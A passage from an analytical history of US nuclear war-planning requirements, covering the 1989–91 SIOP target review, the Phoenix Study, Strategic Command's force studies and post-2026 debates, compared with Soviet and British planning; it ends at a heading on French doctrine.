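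President Carter's directive PD-59, signed in July 1980, called for a secure reserve, forces and communications that could last through a prolonged war, and the means to find and attack new targets during the fighting. His administration also reduced the emphasis on economic recovery targets, which had proved hard to define. President Reagan's directive NSDD-13 replaced PD-59 in October 1981 and kept its main demands.

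### Soviet growth and hardened silos

The Soviet forces that these plans had to cover had changed greatly. McNamara credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 intercontinental missile launchers in September 1961, and Kissinger recalled about 1,600 missiles in 1973. From the mid-1970s, Leitenberg writes, the United States lost much of its ability to destroy Soviet strategic forces. The Soviet Union had built more missiles, put MIRVs on them and hardened its silos, while US forces had not declined.

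Hardening has a large effect on the number of weapons needed. A common approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

R is the distance at which the explosion can destroy the silo, and C is the radius within which half the warheads land. The National Security Archive gives C as 1.1 nautical miles for the first Minuteman and about 0.3 for Minuteman II. Suppose R is 0.3 nautical miles against an older silo. Leitenberg gives the example of a silo hardened to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, up from 300, which cuts R roughly in half.

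| Missile and silo | Chance one warhead destroys it | Warheads needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First Minuteman, older silo | 5% | 45 |
| Minuteman II, older silo | 50% | 4 |
| Minuteman II, hardened silo | 16% | 14 |

The figures leave out missile failures and are only illustrative. They show why planners wanted accuracy so badly, and why the Soviet Union could cancel most of the gain from greater accuracy by strengthening its silos with more concrete. Even with very accurate warheads, analysts usually assumed two for each silo. For 1,600 missiles that comes to 3,200 warheads, far more than the 1,800 on McNamara's planned Minuteman force. In 1985 Leitenberg found that the United States still had too few accurate warheads on land-based missiles to aim two at every Soviet silo, while the Soviet Union had enough to aim two at every American silo.

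Part of the added requirement came from a real change in Soviet forces. But that change justified more warheads only if attacking silos was worth attempting. A White House committee's study from the early 1970s, drawing on the Joint Chiefs' own analysis, concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force and so could not significantly limit damage to the United States. At the time, the plan assigned some 3,200 weapons to that task.

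Paul Nitze, a former senior official, argued that the balance still mattered. If Soviet missiles could destroy most American silos with only some of their warheads, an American president might not dare to retaliate, because the Soviet Union could use the rest to destroy American cities. Soviet leaders could exploit that fear in a crisis without firing. Richard Garwin, McGeorge Bundy and others replied that such an attack would probably fail, and that no Soviet leader could count on the United States not to strike back. American submarines at sea strongly supported their argument, since an attack on silos would leave the submarines unharmed. If they were right, the United States needed only the ability to retaliate against cities, along with better warning and command.

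The Reagan administration partly accepted this view in 1983. A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft accepted that American silos would remain vulnerable and judged this tolerable as long as other parts of the force could survive. It still recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing silos. Congress limited the number to 50, and the Air Force finished deploying them, with a total of 500 warheads, in December 1988.

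## 1989 to 2026: the nuclear target list is cut, and pressure to expand returns

In November 1988, SAC completed its most extensive revision of the SIOP in a decade. *Nuclear Alert After the Cold War* (Arkin and Norris, 1993) puts the target list at about 12,500 installations at that time. By 1994 it held about 3,000. *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, published in the Los Angeles Times when the cuts began, reported that planners had made only two earlier cuts since 1945, both smaller, and had quickly found new targets for any weapons added later.

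### A civilian team reads the plan

*The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* (Fred Kaplan, 2022) describes a 1989 briefing on the war plan for Dick Cheney, who had become secretary of defense that year. (Fred Kaplan is a journalist, not the Edward Kaplan who defended the Air Force's early plans.) Cheney asked Franklin Miller, a civilian who advised him on strategic weapons, to sit in. The plan assigned 725 nuclear weapons to the Soviet transport network. Cheney asked the SAC general giving the briefing why, and the general promised an answer but never sent one. Miller noticed that the briefing left out limited options, which presidents had been ordering since 1974. Cheney sent Miller to Omaha to review the whole plan and told SAC's officers to let him see everything.

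GAO dates the review from November 1989 to May 1991 and says Cheney and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff started it. A former senior military official told the Los Angeles Times that military leaders had asked for it because strategic forces had "grown almost mindlessly" in competition with the Soviet Union. General Lee Butler had pushed for reform as head of the Joint Staff's plans directorate. *Reining in Nuclear War Planners* (Tannenwald 2020), a review of Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb*, traces the civilian effort back to the Reagan administration. These accounts are compatible but divide the credit differently, with Kaplan giving most of it to the civilians.

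Miller's access was unusual even by military standards. Butler recalls in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that he had never seen the entire war plan until he took command of SAC in January 1991, although he had held Washington jobs that set policy for it. Earlier civilian officials had written guidance and received briefings, but Miller's small team, which included Gil Klinger, could compare the guidance with the individual targets and the weapons assigned to them.

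### What the team found

The Soviet Union had an old missile defence system near Moscow with 68 interceptors, and the plan required near-total certainty of destroying it. SAC's intelligence staff judged that each interceptor had a high chance of shooting down an incoming warhead. The planners therefore assigned 69 warheads to the site, though they would need that many to get one through only if every interceptor worked perfectly.

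Suppose instead that each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success and that the defenders spread their shots evenly. Of 40 attacking warheads, 28 would face two interceptors and 12 would face one. The chance that at least one warhead got through would be:

1 − (0.96^28 × 0.8^12) ≈ 0.98

The example ignores warheads that fail by themselves, but it shows that assuming a perfect defence instead of a very good one could add 29 warheads to the requirement. After the Cold War, American inspectors found that the real system was useless. The planners could not have been sure of that in 1989, so some pessimism was reasonable.

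Other excesses did not depend on uncertain intelligence. To defeat the Soviet tank army, the planners targeted the tanks, the factory that built them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed ore for the mill, and the mine. Some SAC analysts had already pointed out that destroying a few central links would disable such a supply chain, but they had not been able to change the plan.

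The planners also divided the work in ways that hid duplication. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* gives an example from Kaplan's book. A factory, the defence ministry and a railway yard in Moscow were all within the blast range of a single weapon, but the plan treated them as separate tasks and assigned several weapons to each. Miller's team counted 689 weapons aimed within 50 miles of Moscow, whereas SIOP-63 had assigned about 80 to the greater Moscow area.

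One of Miller's assistants asked a JSTPS officer how the cuts under negotiation with the Soviet Union would affect SAC's ability to deter a war or limit the damage. The officer replied that he did not do that kind of analysis. The JSTPS was not allowed to set requirements or judge whether an attack with a given number of weapons would be militarily effective. It assigned the weapons SAC had to the targets on the list.

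The SIOP was thus still a capabilities plan, as it had been in 1960. Yet in 1990 General Jack Chain, who commanded SAC and directed the JSTPS, told Congress that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets. His planners were finding targets for the weapons available, so the number of targets did not establish how much destruction the United States needed to threaten.

### What Cheney and Butler removed

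The review cut targets and changed the rules for attacking those that remained. About 1,000 of the deleted targets were in Eastern Europe, including steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia. Others were doubtful sites in the Soviet Union, such as reserve airstrips and empty alternative command posts. The reviewers also criticized the practice of assigning four or more weapons to a single underground command centre, and damage standards they considered needlessly high. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the results and sent them to Cheney for approval.

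Butler continued the work as commander of SAC and director of the JSTPS. He examined every target himself, which took three years, though he recalls that he was convinced within three months that the plan was grotesque. He told Congress that he would also check every weapon proposed for each target. General Power, who held the same two posts thirty years earlier, had resisted almost every outside attempt to shorten the target list.

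Sources disagree about how many targets Cheney's review itself removed. Nukestrat's *The Phoenix Study* reports a cut of 2,500 and links it to Cheney's orders. Arkin and Norris write that routine annual revisions removed 2,500 of the 12,500 targets without any new guidance from the president, and that Cheney's review then removed 2,000 of the remaining 10,000. Elsewhere they put the review's cut closer to 3,000. The Los Angeles Times reported a cut of between 1,000 and more than 2,000 from a list of about 8,500.

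The sources agree more closely on the totals than on the individual cuts. A fall from 12,500 targets to 8,000 is a 36 percent reduction, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reviews Its Strategic Nuclear Deterrence Plans* reported a cut of more than a third since 1989. The most likely explanation is that two cuts of roughly similar size came close together, and that some accounts credited the first to Cheney. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001), a study of declassified documents, reports a larger fall, from about 16,000 targets in the mid-1980s to 7,000 in 1991, partly because it starts earlier. Butler's figures, which fall from 12,500 to 3,000, probably include some cuts made before he took command.

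In *Rethinking Nuclear Policy*, a 2016 essay in Foreign Affairs, Fred Kaplan writes, citing Butler's memoir, that the nuclear requirement fell from 10,000 weapons to 5,888. The civilians thought even the lower figure was too high but accepted it as a compromise.

### Why the list shrank

| Date | Event | Approximate targets |
|---|---|---|
| November 1988 | SAC completes a major revision of the SIOP | 12,500 |
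| November 1989 | The Berlin Wall falls and the targeting review begins | |
| January 1991 | Butler takes command of SAC | |
| May 1991 | The review ends | 8,000 |
| July 1991 | The United States and Soviet Union sign START | |
| September 1991 | Bush announces unilateral reductions | |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | |
| 1992 | Planners remove another 3,200 targets in the 1992 plan cycle | 4,800 |
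| 1994 | Butler retires | 3,000 |

By these figures, planners had cut 4,500 targets before the Soviet Union dissolved, nearly half of the total reduction of 9,500. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, directly explains less than a quarter of those 4,500 cuts, the 1,000 or so East European targets. According to the second Los Angeles Times report, the rest came from a more realistic reading of presidential guidance and from recognising that nuclear explosions do widespread damage beyond their blast. In recognising this wider damage, planners partly accepted an argument the Navy had made in 1960, though Butler recalls that the plan he inherited still counted only blast.

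The Soviet nuclear threat had not fallen as much as the target list. Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, indicated in 1991 that the Soviet Union was still modernising its long-range forces as fast as before. The United States could drop many targets while its main opponent's nuclear forces remained strong, which suggests that those targets had never been necessary. The record before 1989 therefore looks bad on the third test for a ratchet, a requirement that stays up when the need falls.

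Political change in Europe and the prospect of smaller budgets did make the cuts easier to defend. The Pentagon expected its spending to fall by 25 percent by 1995, and it cut its planned purchase of B-2 bombers from 132 to 75. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was expected to reduce American strategic weapons from about 12,000 to 9,000 during the decade. The treaty's limit was 6,000, but its rules counted fewer weapons per bomber than each could carry. With fewer weapons to assign, planners needed fewer targets. The second test, whether a requirement follows what a country can buy, is therefore met when arsenals shrink as well as when they grow.

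Arms control also lowered requirements by the planners' own calculations, because a counterforce requirement rises with the opponent's forces and can fall with them. Each Soviet silo eliminated under START removed an aimpoint. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 1992 that the treaty would shrink the target list as well as the American force, so the United States could keep roughly the same levels of damage and coverage.

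Kaplan argues in his Foreign Affairs essay that civilian control of the plan reduced the arsenal much more than treaties did. The dates partly support him, since the review ended before either country had signed START. But negotiations were already under way, budgets were falling and the planners expected to lose weapons. The reviewers probably needed access to individual targets to find the duplication, since nobody could have seen it in a summary briefing. It is much harder to say whether Cheney could have enforced the cuts in, say, 1983.

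### Bush's unilateral reductions

An attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 led President George H. W. Bush to order an urgent reassessment of American nuclear forces. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw and dismantle most of its short-range nuclear weapons. He also took bombers off alert, along with the 450 Minuteman II missiles that START was due to eliminate over seven years. Cheney called this the biggest change in the deployment of American nuclear weapons since 1954. President Gorbachev responded with comparable Soviet measures on 5 October.

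Bush had acted without waiting for a treaty or for the planners to calculate a new requirement. Butler had recommended taking the bombers off alert, and he recalls cancelling $40 billion of new strategic weapons programmes under his authority. In January 1992 Bush cancelled several more programmes and proposed eliminating land-based missiles with multiple warheads. That June, he and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia agreed to a limit of 3,000 to 3,500 strategic weapons each, and the agreement became the START II treaty.

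The effect on readiness was smaller than the announcement suggested. Arkin and Norris found that American missile submarines spent 58 percent of 1992 at sea, up from 40–47 percent of the year in the 1970s and 1980s, which made up for some of the warheads taken off alert. The number of strategic warheads on alert fell from about 5,000 in 1985 to 3,400 in 1993, but their share of the force stayed at a little over 40 percent. The war plan still required a certain number of warheads to be ready, so the Navy was not defying the president by keeping its submarines at sea longer.

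### The Phoenix rule

A few weeks before Bush's announcement, SAC finished the Phoenix Study, which drew on more than 40 years of nuclear planning and tried to set out rules of thumb for how many weapons the country needed. The government has released only parts of the study. In one example from those parts, eight aimpoints take 20 warheads, an average of 2.5 each, compared with about three in SIOP-62.

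The study assumed that any warhead that arrived would do the required damage, so the ratio reflects only the probability of arrival. If planners assign two warheads to four of the aimpoints and three to the other four, the chance of success depends on how likely each warhead is to arrive:

| Chance each warhead arrives | Success with two | Success with three | Average for eight aimpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
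| 60% | 84% | 94% | 89% |
| 70% | 91% | 97% | 94% |
| 80% | 96% | 99% | 98% |

These percentages are illustrative and assume that failures are independent. They suggest that the rule is cautious but not absurd, especially if planners have to allow for losses to a Soviet first strike. If 80 percent of warheads arrived and planners accepted 96 percent assurance, they would need only two warheads per aimpoint, or 4,800 instead of 6,000 for the same 2,400 aimpoints.

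Kristensen used the ratio of warheads to aimpoints to calculate how many aimpoints different treaty limits would allow. A force of 6,000 warheads could cover 2,400 aimpoints, the 3,500 allowed under START II could cover 1,400, and 2,500 could cover 1,000. Nautilus Institute's *The Phoenix Study* estimates that 1,400 aimpoints might cover up to 2,000 installations. The calculation assumes that every warhead is available for the plan, although some would stay in reserve. It also cannot show whether any of the targets is worth attacking.

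### Strategic Command studies its own needs

The official *History of the United States Strategic Command* records that the command replaced SAC on 1 June 1992, with Butler as its first commander. It brought Navy and Air Force nuclear planning together. Cheney's policy staff hoped a single command would analyse forces more impartially than the two services had. But the organisation that would use the weapons was now also the main source of advice on how many to keep.

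In November 1992 the command briefed Cheney and Powell on its "preferred force structure" for START II. It wanted to keep all three kinds of strategic force and multiple warheads on submarine missiles, and to have at least 18 missile submarines. In 1993 it tested this preference in a study called Sun City, which compared nine possible forces. Option 1 was the force it had already recommended. That option and five others each had 3,500 warheads, and the last three had far fewer.

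The study gave each alternative a "penalty for capability lost as compared to Option 1". Under such a rule, a smaller or less varied force almost inevitably scores worse, whether or not anyone needs the lost capability. Sun City found Option 1 best. The method is reasonable for choosing between forces of the same size, because it shows what is lost by having, for example, fewer bombers and more submarines, but it is a poor way to decide whether 3,500 warheads are too many. The command had examined the three smallest forces mainly to learn what smaller target lists would require.

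Les Aspin, President Clinton's first secretary of defense, began the Nuclear Posture Review in 1993, intending to reconsider all of this. Kristensen found that Strategic Command contributed at virtually every step and concluded that Sun City largely determined the outcome. The review, which ended in September 1994, kept the three kinds of force and the START II level. It also kept thousands of warheads in storage as a "hedge", so that the United States could put them back on missiles if Russia became hostile again.

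The evidence of the command's influence is strong, but the command did not get everything it wanted. The 1994 review settled on 14 missile submarines, not 18, and rejected a proposal for more nuclear planning against China. The command had also accepted a force about a third the size of the one SAC had in the late 1980s. The documents are consistent both with the view that the users of the weapons stopped the cuts and with the view that officials adopted a cautious plan because nobody knew what Russia would become.

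In 1996 Strategic Command advised against going below 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads. The following March, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki to aim for that same range in a further treaty, which they never concluded. The command also argued that cutting American missile silos might be destabilising because it would leave Russia with fewer targets to attack. This argument has some logic, since an attacker who must destroy hundreds of silos has to launch a large, unmistakable attack. Kaplan replies that a dozen or two silos would serve that purpose, and that submarines would survive to retaliate anyway.

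### New targets and renewed deference

As the list of Russian targets shrank, planners looked for targets in other countries. Butler announced in 1993 that the command's focus now included any potentially hostile country that had or wanted weapons of mass destruction, and he set up an intelligence centre to study targets in those countries. The Navy considered new uses for its Trident missiles, although the admiral in charge of submarine warfare doubted that nuclear threats against smaller countries were credible. In 1994 an extension of Sun City devoted 13 pages to possible conflicts with China. Planners had removed China from the SIOP in 1982, and they put it back in 1998 after new guidance from Clinton.

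These changes made non-Russian targets more important but did not reverse the overall decline. By 2016, according to Kaplan's Foreign Affairs essay, the United States had 2,070 nuclear weapons on its missiles and assigned to its bombers, and another 2,508 in storage. But further cuts had become difficult, even for a president who wanted them.

*Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of civilian deference to the military, examines three attempts by President Obama to change nuclear policy. The military's preferences prevailed each time, even though his officials had plenty of competing advice from inside and outside the government. The study concludes that civilians often defer because opposing military advice hurts them politically, not because they lack information. A Carnegie Endowment review of Kaplan's book (2020) describes Obama opening a meeting on nuclear policy with "Let's stipulate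 that this is all insane", though he knew he lacked the political capital to go much further than a 2010 treaty with Russia.

That treaty, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. To win the Senate's approval, Obama promised to modernise or replace all three kinds of strategic force. In 2022 Congress approved $51 billion for nuclear weapons, nearly 20 percent more than the year before, according to Kaplan. Much of the money was for replacing old systems, so the spending doesn't by itself show that the warhead requirement had risen.

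The 1989 review left open whether information is enough to restrain requirements. Obama had information, and his limited results suggest that it is not enough. Miller had information too, but he also had a secretary of defense who backed him, a commander who wanted the same result and a Congress looking for savings.

### Two large nuclear rivals

The main argument for a larger force now concerns China. In October 2023 the Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan body appointed by Congress, concluded that the country had to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. It called the existing modernisation programme necessary but not sufficient, without saying how many warheads would be enough. Its recommendations included preparing to return stored warheads to missiles, putting several warheads on each new land-based missile, and buying more bombers and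 submarines.

The Biden administration was more cautious. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued in June 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors' combined nuclear forces to deter them. Biden's 2024 guidance nevertheless directed planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, and in a public summary that November the Pentagon acknowledged that the size of the force might have to change.

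New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and in September 2025 President Putin had offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The expiry removed a legal ceiling on deployed warheads, but it did not create a need for more. The United States could exceed the old limit by deploying warheads from the hedge, without making new ones. That is useful if the threat grows quickly, but it also makes an increase possible before anyone has shown that it is necessary.

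How much China adds to the warhead requirement depends on what the weapons are for. By 2023 the Pentagon had counted at least 300 new Chinese missile silos. If each were a separate aimpoint, targeting them at the Phoenix ratio would take 750 warheads, nearly half the New START limit of 1,550. Supporters of a larger force can argue that this limit dates from a time when China had few long-range missiles, and that a war with one rival might tempt the other to attack while American forces were depleted. American allies in Europe and Asia might then doubt that the United States could protect both.

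The same 300 silos add little or nothing if the purpose is to retaliate against cities and industry. Some silos might also be empty by the time American warheads arrived, and China could respond to a larger American force by building more. Kaplan argued in 2016 that if the United States calculated it needed 1,000 weapons, it should not matter whether a hostile country had ten times as many. SAC had taken a similar view of second rivals in the Phoenix Study: "Handle the Soviet Union and you can deter all other potential threats." But that was easy to accept because China's arsenal was then so small.

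Matching rivals' combined numbers is also an old idea. In 1991 a study group under Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, advised SAC's commander that the American total should reflect the Russian arsenal and never fall below the combined forces of China, Britain and France. Britain and France were American allies, so the rule could have raised the requirement without any increase in the threat.

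The United States already held a reserve of strategic weapons that could be used to deal with a second opponent. In 1991, GAO reported, commanders kept these weapons out of the main attack so that the country could still exert influence after a nuclear exchange and "prevent coercion from any source". A larger Chinese force could justify a larger reserve. To work out how much larger, planners would have to decide which targets the reserve must be able to destroy, including whether it must be able to destroy China's silos.

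## Was it bureaucracy or the rival? Evidence from other nuclear states

It is hard to tell from the American record alone whether bureaucracy or the Soviet threat raised nuclear requirements, because the Soviet arsenal grew during the same years that the American services competed for missions. Four other countries planned for nuclear war under different institutions. The Soviet Union built an arsenal on the American scale, while Britain, France and China each managed for decades with a few hundred weapons.

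### What the bureaucratic explanation predicts

Graham Allison gave the bureaucratic explanation its best-known form in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He compared three models of how governments act. In the rational actor model, a government behaves like one person weighing benefits and drawbacks. In the organizational process model, its actions come from large organisations following their routines. In the governmental politics model, they result from bargaining among officials whose posts shape how they see the national interest. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, credit him with spelling out explanations that earlier writers had left implicit.

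Allison thought career officials sincerely come to believe that the country needs their organisation to be healthy, and that its health depends on keeping its missions and equipment. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, added in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that a service fights hardest for whatever it regards as its essence. The Air Force of the 1950s saw flying bombers as its essence.

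If this is right, an officer's service should predict which weapons he favoured. It usually did, as when the Air Force asked for 600 Minuteman missiles and no Polaris. *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013) describes a similar shift in doctrine. Air Force leaders opposed any limited nuclear attack until about 1960. They began to promote striking Soviet forces and sparing cities once the Navy had Polaris, which was thought too inaccurate to hit protected military targets.

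But governments do not always buy what a military service wants. Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that presidents choose the senior officials and decide whom to listen to, so bureaucracies get their way mainly on matters the president ignores. The political scientist Robert Art made a similar point about "bread and butter issues" such as procurement. A fair test of Allison's bargaining model would therefore examine routine purchases that presidents ignore, to see whether they change when power passes from one group of officials to another.

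### A test on the US Navy

Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, carried out such a test on the US Navy. Its officers belong to informal "unions" of aviators, surface sailors and submariners, which compete for money and promotion. The chief of naval operations comes from one of these unions and has great influence over what the Navy buys, and presidents seldom interfere. Rhodes found no evidence in Lyndon Johnson's presidential library that Johnson had ever considered what the Navy as a whole should look like, although many of its ships were nearing the end of their lives.

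Rhodes examined aircraft's share of the procurement budget from 1956 to 1988, the types of ship built from 1953 to 1988, and changes in the fleet's make-up from 1950 to 1986. He used regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors, to test whether the chief's union made a difference. He allowed for wars and, in the budget analysis, for long-term trends.

The chief's union did not help predict aircraft's share of the procurement budget. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became chief in 1970, wrote that he had corrected his three predecessors' overemphasis on aviation. Aircraft received 34.5 percent of the procurement budget under Zumwalt and 35.5 percent under those predecessors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under his immediate predecessor, the share was 31.6 percent, lower than under Zumwalt. Submariners who became chief did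 not build more submarines. The Navy did build more amphibious and mine warfare vessels during wars.

Rhodes proposed that ideas explain the Navy's choices better than interests do. Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval historian of the late nineteenth century, taught that a navy exists to defeat the enemy's main fleet, and many American officers had absorbed this view. An aviator and a surface officer who both believed it would buy much the same ships.

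The study is strong evidence against the simple view that officials in power steer money to their own group. It is less informative about nuclear requirements. Rhodes left out ballistic missile submarines because the president and the secretary of defense, in consultation with Congress, decided how many to build. He also measured shares rather than totals. If the three unions had agreed to protect one another's shares and ask for more money together, his figures would show no effect even as the Navy's total requirement rose. The result for submariners is weaker than the one for aviators, because no submariner held the post between 1947 and 1982. When one did, Admiral Hyman Rickover, the most powerful advocate of nuclear submarines, had just been forced to retire.

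Rhodes was also testing the bargaining model, but much of the SIOP evidence concerns routines. A planner who counts only blast damage, or lists every airfield that fits a category, raises the requirement whichever service he belongs to.

### How weapons programmes began in two systems

Matthew Evangelista compared the American and Soviet systems in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), using the development of tactical nuclear weapons as his main case. He found that American programmes tended to start with scientists and officers who saw a technical possibility, built support for it in the services, industry and Congress, and then presented it as the answer to a threat. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and centralisation discouraged such initiative, and large efforts tended to begin only when leaders decided to respond to something a foreign rival had done.

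If Evangelista is right, bureaucratic pressure explains the start of many American programmes better than the start of Soviet ones. Yet both countries ended up with tens of thousands of weapons, so a country can build a large arsenal without its programmes being promoted from below. His comparison also concerns how new kinds of weapon began, not how many were built. A country may start building a missile in answer to a rival and then build too many for internal reasons.

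### Soviet designers and factories

Former Soviet officials described something like this in interviews with BDM, a Pentagon contractor, around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes BDM's 1995 study. According to the interviews, the heads of the defence industries had more say than the military high command over how many weapons the country built. They worked through the Military-Industrial Commission and a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was too ill from the mid-1970s to control them. Dmitri Ustinov, who had long overseen the arms industry for the party, became defence minister in 1976 and took the weapons-ordering office away from the General Staff.

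Vitalii Kataev, a senior official in the Central Committee department, recalled that a missile factory's director once asked Ustinov to take a few dozen extra missiles. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?", and Ustinov took them. Another specialist cited studies from 1979 that found ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces needed for alert duty.

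Rivalry between design bureaus also led to duplication. In July 1969 Brezhnev and some 50 or 60 officials met near Yalta to choose between two new intercontinental missiles. Vladimir Chelomei's SS-19 carried six warheads. Mikhail Yangel's SS-17 carried four but had a better chance of surviving an attack. Brezhnev could not decide, and the Soviet Union built both. A retired general of the missile forces said the country had as many as 12 types of intercontinental missile in service at once.

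These stories fit the second test for a ratchet, since the factories' output helped set the requirement. But not all of the missiles in storage added to the threat. Each side had a limited number of launchers, which the 1972 agreement froze, and a spare missile with no launcher was mostly a waste of money. The duplicate designs mattered more because the Soviet Union deployed them.

Soviet leaders also had reasons to fear the United States. Nearly all the Soviet officials in the study said they had believed it was preparing for a first strike. Satellite photographs showed American missile silos that looked poorly protected and stood close together, and Soviet officers concluded that such missiles made sense only if the Americans meant to fire them first. American plans did include a pre-emptive attack, which the history of SIOP-63, quoted by Burr, defines as a launch on "unequivocal strategic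 warning" of a Soviet attack.

A country that feared a first strike would likely protect its missiles and learn to launch them quickly. The Soviet Union eventually did both, over opposition from its own arms establishment. In 1966 a deputy defence minister argued that the money for stronger silos would buy 72 more launchers. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the main missile research institute, replied that they could build even more launchers out of wood. He won only because Ustinov and Brezhnev supported him. Fear of the United States explains the stronger silos well, but the factories' interests better explain the number and variety of missiles.

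The two countries also set different standards for destroying a silo. In tests between 1964 and 1966, Soviet analysts counted a missile as destroyed if it could not be launched within a few hours, so a jammed silo door was enough. American planners wanted permanent damage that satellites could see. Each standard had a rationale, but the American one was harder to meet and so would tend to require more weapons.

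BDM's analysts concluded that the Soviet build-up would probably have gone ahead whether or not the United States added weapons, although Soviet designers often copied American technology. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not fully convinced that industry had set the size of the force. Many of the witnesses were officers who resented the industrialists, so their testimony should be read with the same caution as the US Navy's complaints about SAC. They were also recalling events decades later, after their country had lost the Cold War.

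Evidence of the industrialists' influence also comes from Kataev and Mozzhorin, who came from the missile establishment, and not only from the officers. The Hoover Institution has a first-person account by a former deputy head of the Central Committee's defence department, who worked in missile design bureaus before he supervised sea-based strategic weapons for the party. People who had built weapons thus helped decide which ones to buy.

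Kataev's papers later gave historians written evidence. Drawing on them in a 2008 article, the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig concluded that the Soviet missiles of the 1970s were less accurate than American analysts had believed and could not have disarmed the American missile force. American fears of a "window of vulnerability" therefore rested partly on an overestimate, as had earlier fears of bomber and missile gaps.

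### Britain and the Moscow criterion

British planners began with large numbers too. In the late 1950s a military study group called JIGSAW tried to work out how much damage would cause the "breakdown" of the Soviet Union. Most of its estimates were for several hundred one-megaton weapons, and one was for 17,670. In *Unacceptable Damage*, Ainslie (2013) uses declassified files to trace what happened next. He was an anti-nuclear campaigner, but he quotes the officials at length.

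In 1959 a committee on the future of the British deterrent chose a standard of being able to destroy 40 cities, which would take 44 one-megaton weapons. Its chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought the number of cities arbitrary and proposed 10. The Royal Air Force considered 10 too few, while the Treasury wanted a low figure to save money. Ministers settled on 15. The Soviet Union had not changed, so the reduction came from bargaining within the British government.

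The Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised ministers, set new criteria in 1962. It judged that Soviet leaders would find the loss of 20 major cities unacceptable, but that losing the five largest might be enough, because the Soviet Union would then be too weak to compete with the United States. The five-city version became known as the "Moscow criterion", a term whose meaning later changed.

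| Year | What Britain had to be able to destroy | Submarines needed at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | The five largest Soviet cities | One with Polaris |
| 1962 | Twenty cities | Two with Polaris |
| 1976 | Moscow, despite its missile defences | Two with Polaris |
| 1978 | Command bunkers in and outside Moscow | Two with Trident C4 |

The meaning changed because the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow. A 1972 Ministry of Defence study argued that these defences showed what Soviet leaders valued most, so a force that could get through them was bound to threaten something vital. The argument has some merit, but it tied the British requirement to Soviet defences even though many large Soviet cities had none. Hermann Bondi, the ministry's chief scientific adviser, had suggested in 1971 that the loss of Riga or Odessa might be enough to deter an attack on Britain alone. A colleague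 asked if he would like to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force for a 50 percent chance of destroying Riga.

Britain paid for Chevaline, an upgrade that used decoys to get Polaris past Moscow's defences. Until it was ready in 1982, Britain could not be sure that a single submarine would inflict the required damage on Moscow. The ministry therefore prepared plans for that submarine to attack ten other cities, and later proposed attacking five instead. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, insisted that this was acceptable only for a time. He argued that openly giving up the ability to hit Moscow would weaken the whole deterrent. He may have been right, but for several years Britain relied on the lower standard whenever it had only one submarine at sea.

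The choice of a successor to Polaris fits the bureaucratic explanation best. An internal Navy review concluded in 1977 that the American Trident C4 missile was the best option, before officials had begun to study what the new force should be able to destroy. When that study was finished, officials persuaded the prime minister, James Callaghan, to withhold it for six months from two ministers who might have used it to challenge Chevaline. One of them, the foreign secretary David Owen, thought the ability to kill a million people would be enough, a number Quinlan considered far too low.

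The study had presented the ability to attack command bunkers as a major advantage of Trident C4. By July 1981 the ministry's chief scientist was arguing that C4 would need four warheads for each bunker and the newer Trident D5 only one. Britain bought D5, mainly because the US Navy was moving to it and Britain had learned with Polaris that keeping a missile in service after the Americans had retired it was costly and difficult. Quinlan later wrote that the usual method had been "assessing what the existing or intended force could do" and then asking if that was enough.

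Even so, the requirement stayed small. In 1964 the Royal Navy used the 20-city standard to argue for a fifth Polaris submarine and lost. It made a similar case for a fifth Trident submarine but got only four. The Royal Air Force had lost the main strategic role after the United States cancelled Skybolt, the air-launched missile that Britain had planned to buy, so no second service was bidding for a comparable force. The Treasury was also involved from the beginning.

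Britain could keep its national target list short partly because NATO had a much longer one. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, puts NATO's target set at more than 18,500 during the Cold War, and American weapons covered most of it. If Britain had had to plan for those targets without allies, its criterion would probably have been very different.

Later governments cut the force further. King's College London's *The UK nuclear warhead stockpile* reports that by the 1998 defence review the number of weapons had fallen by more than half since the 1970s, and that in 2006 the government decided to keep fewer than 160 available warheads. In 2021, however, the government raised the ceiling on the total stockpile to 260. It cited the "evolving security environment", which King's College London links to the growth of the Russian and Chinese arsenals.

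### French sufficiency

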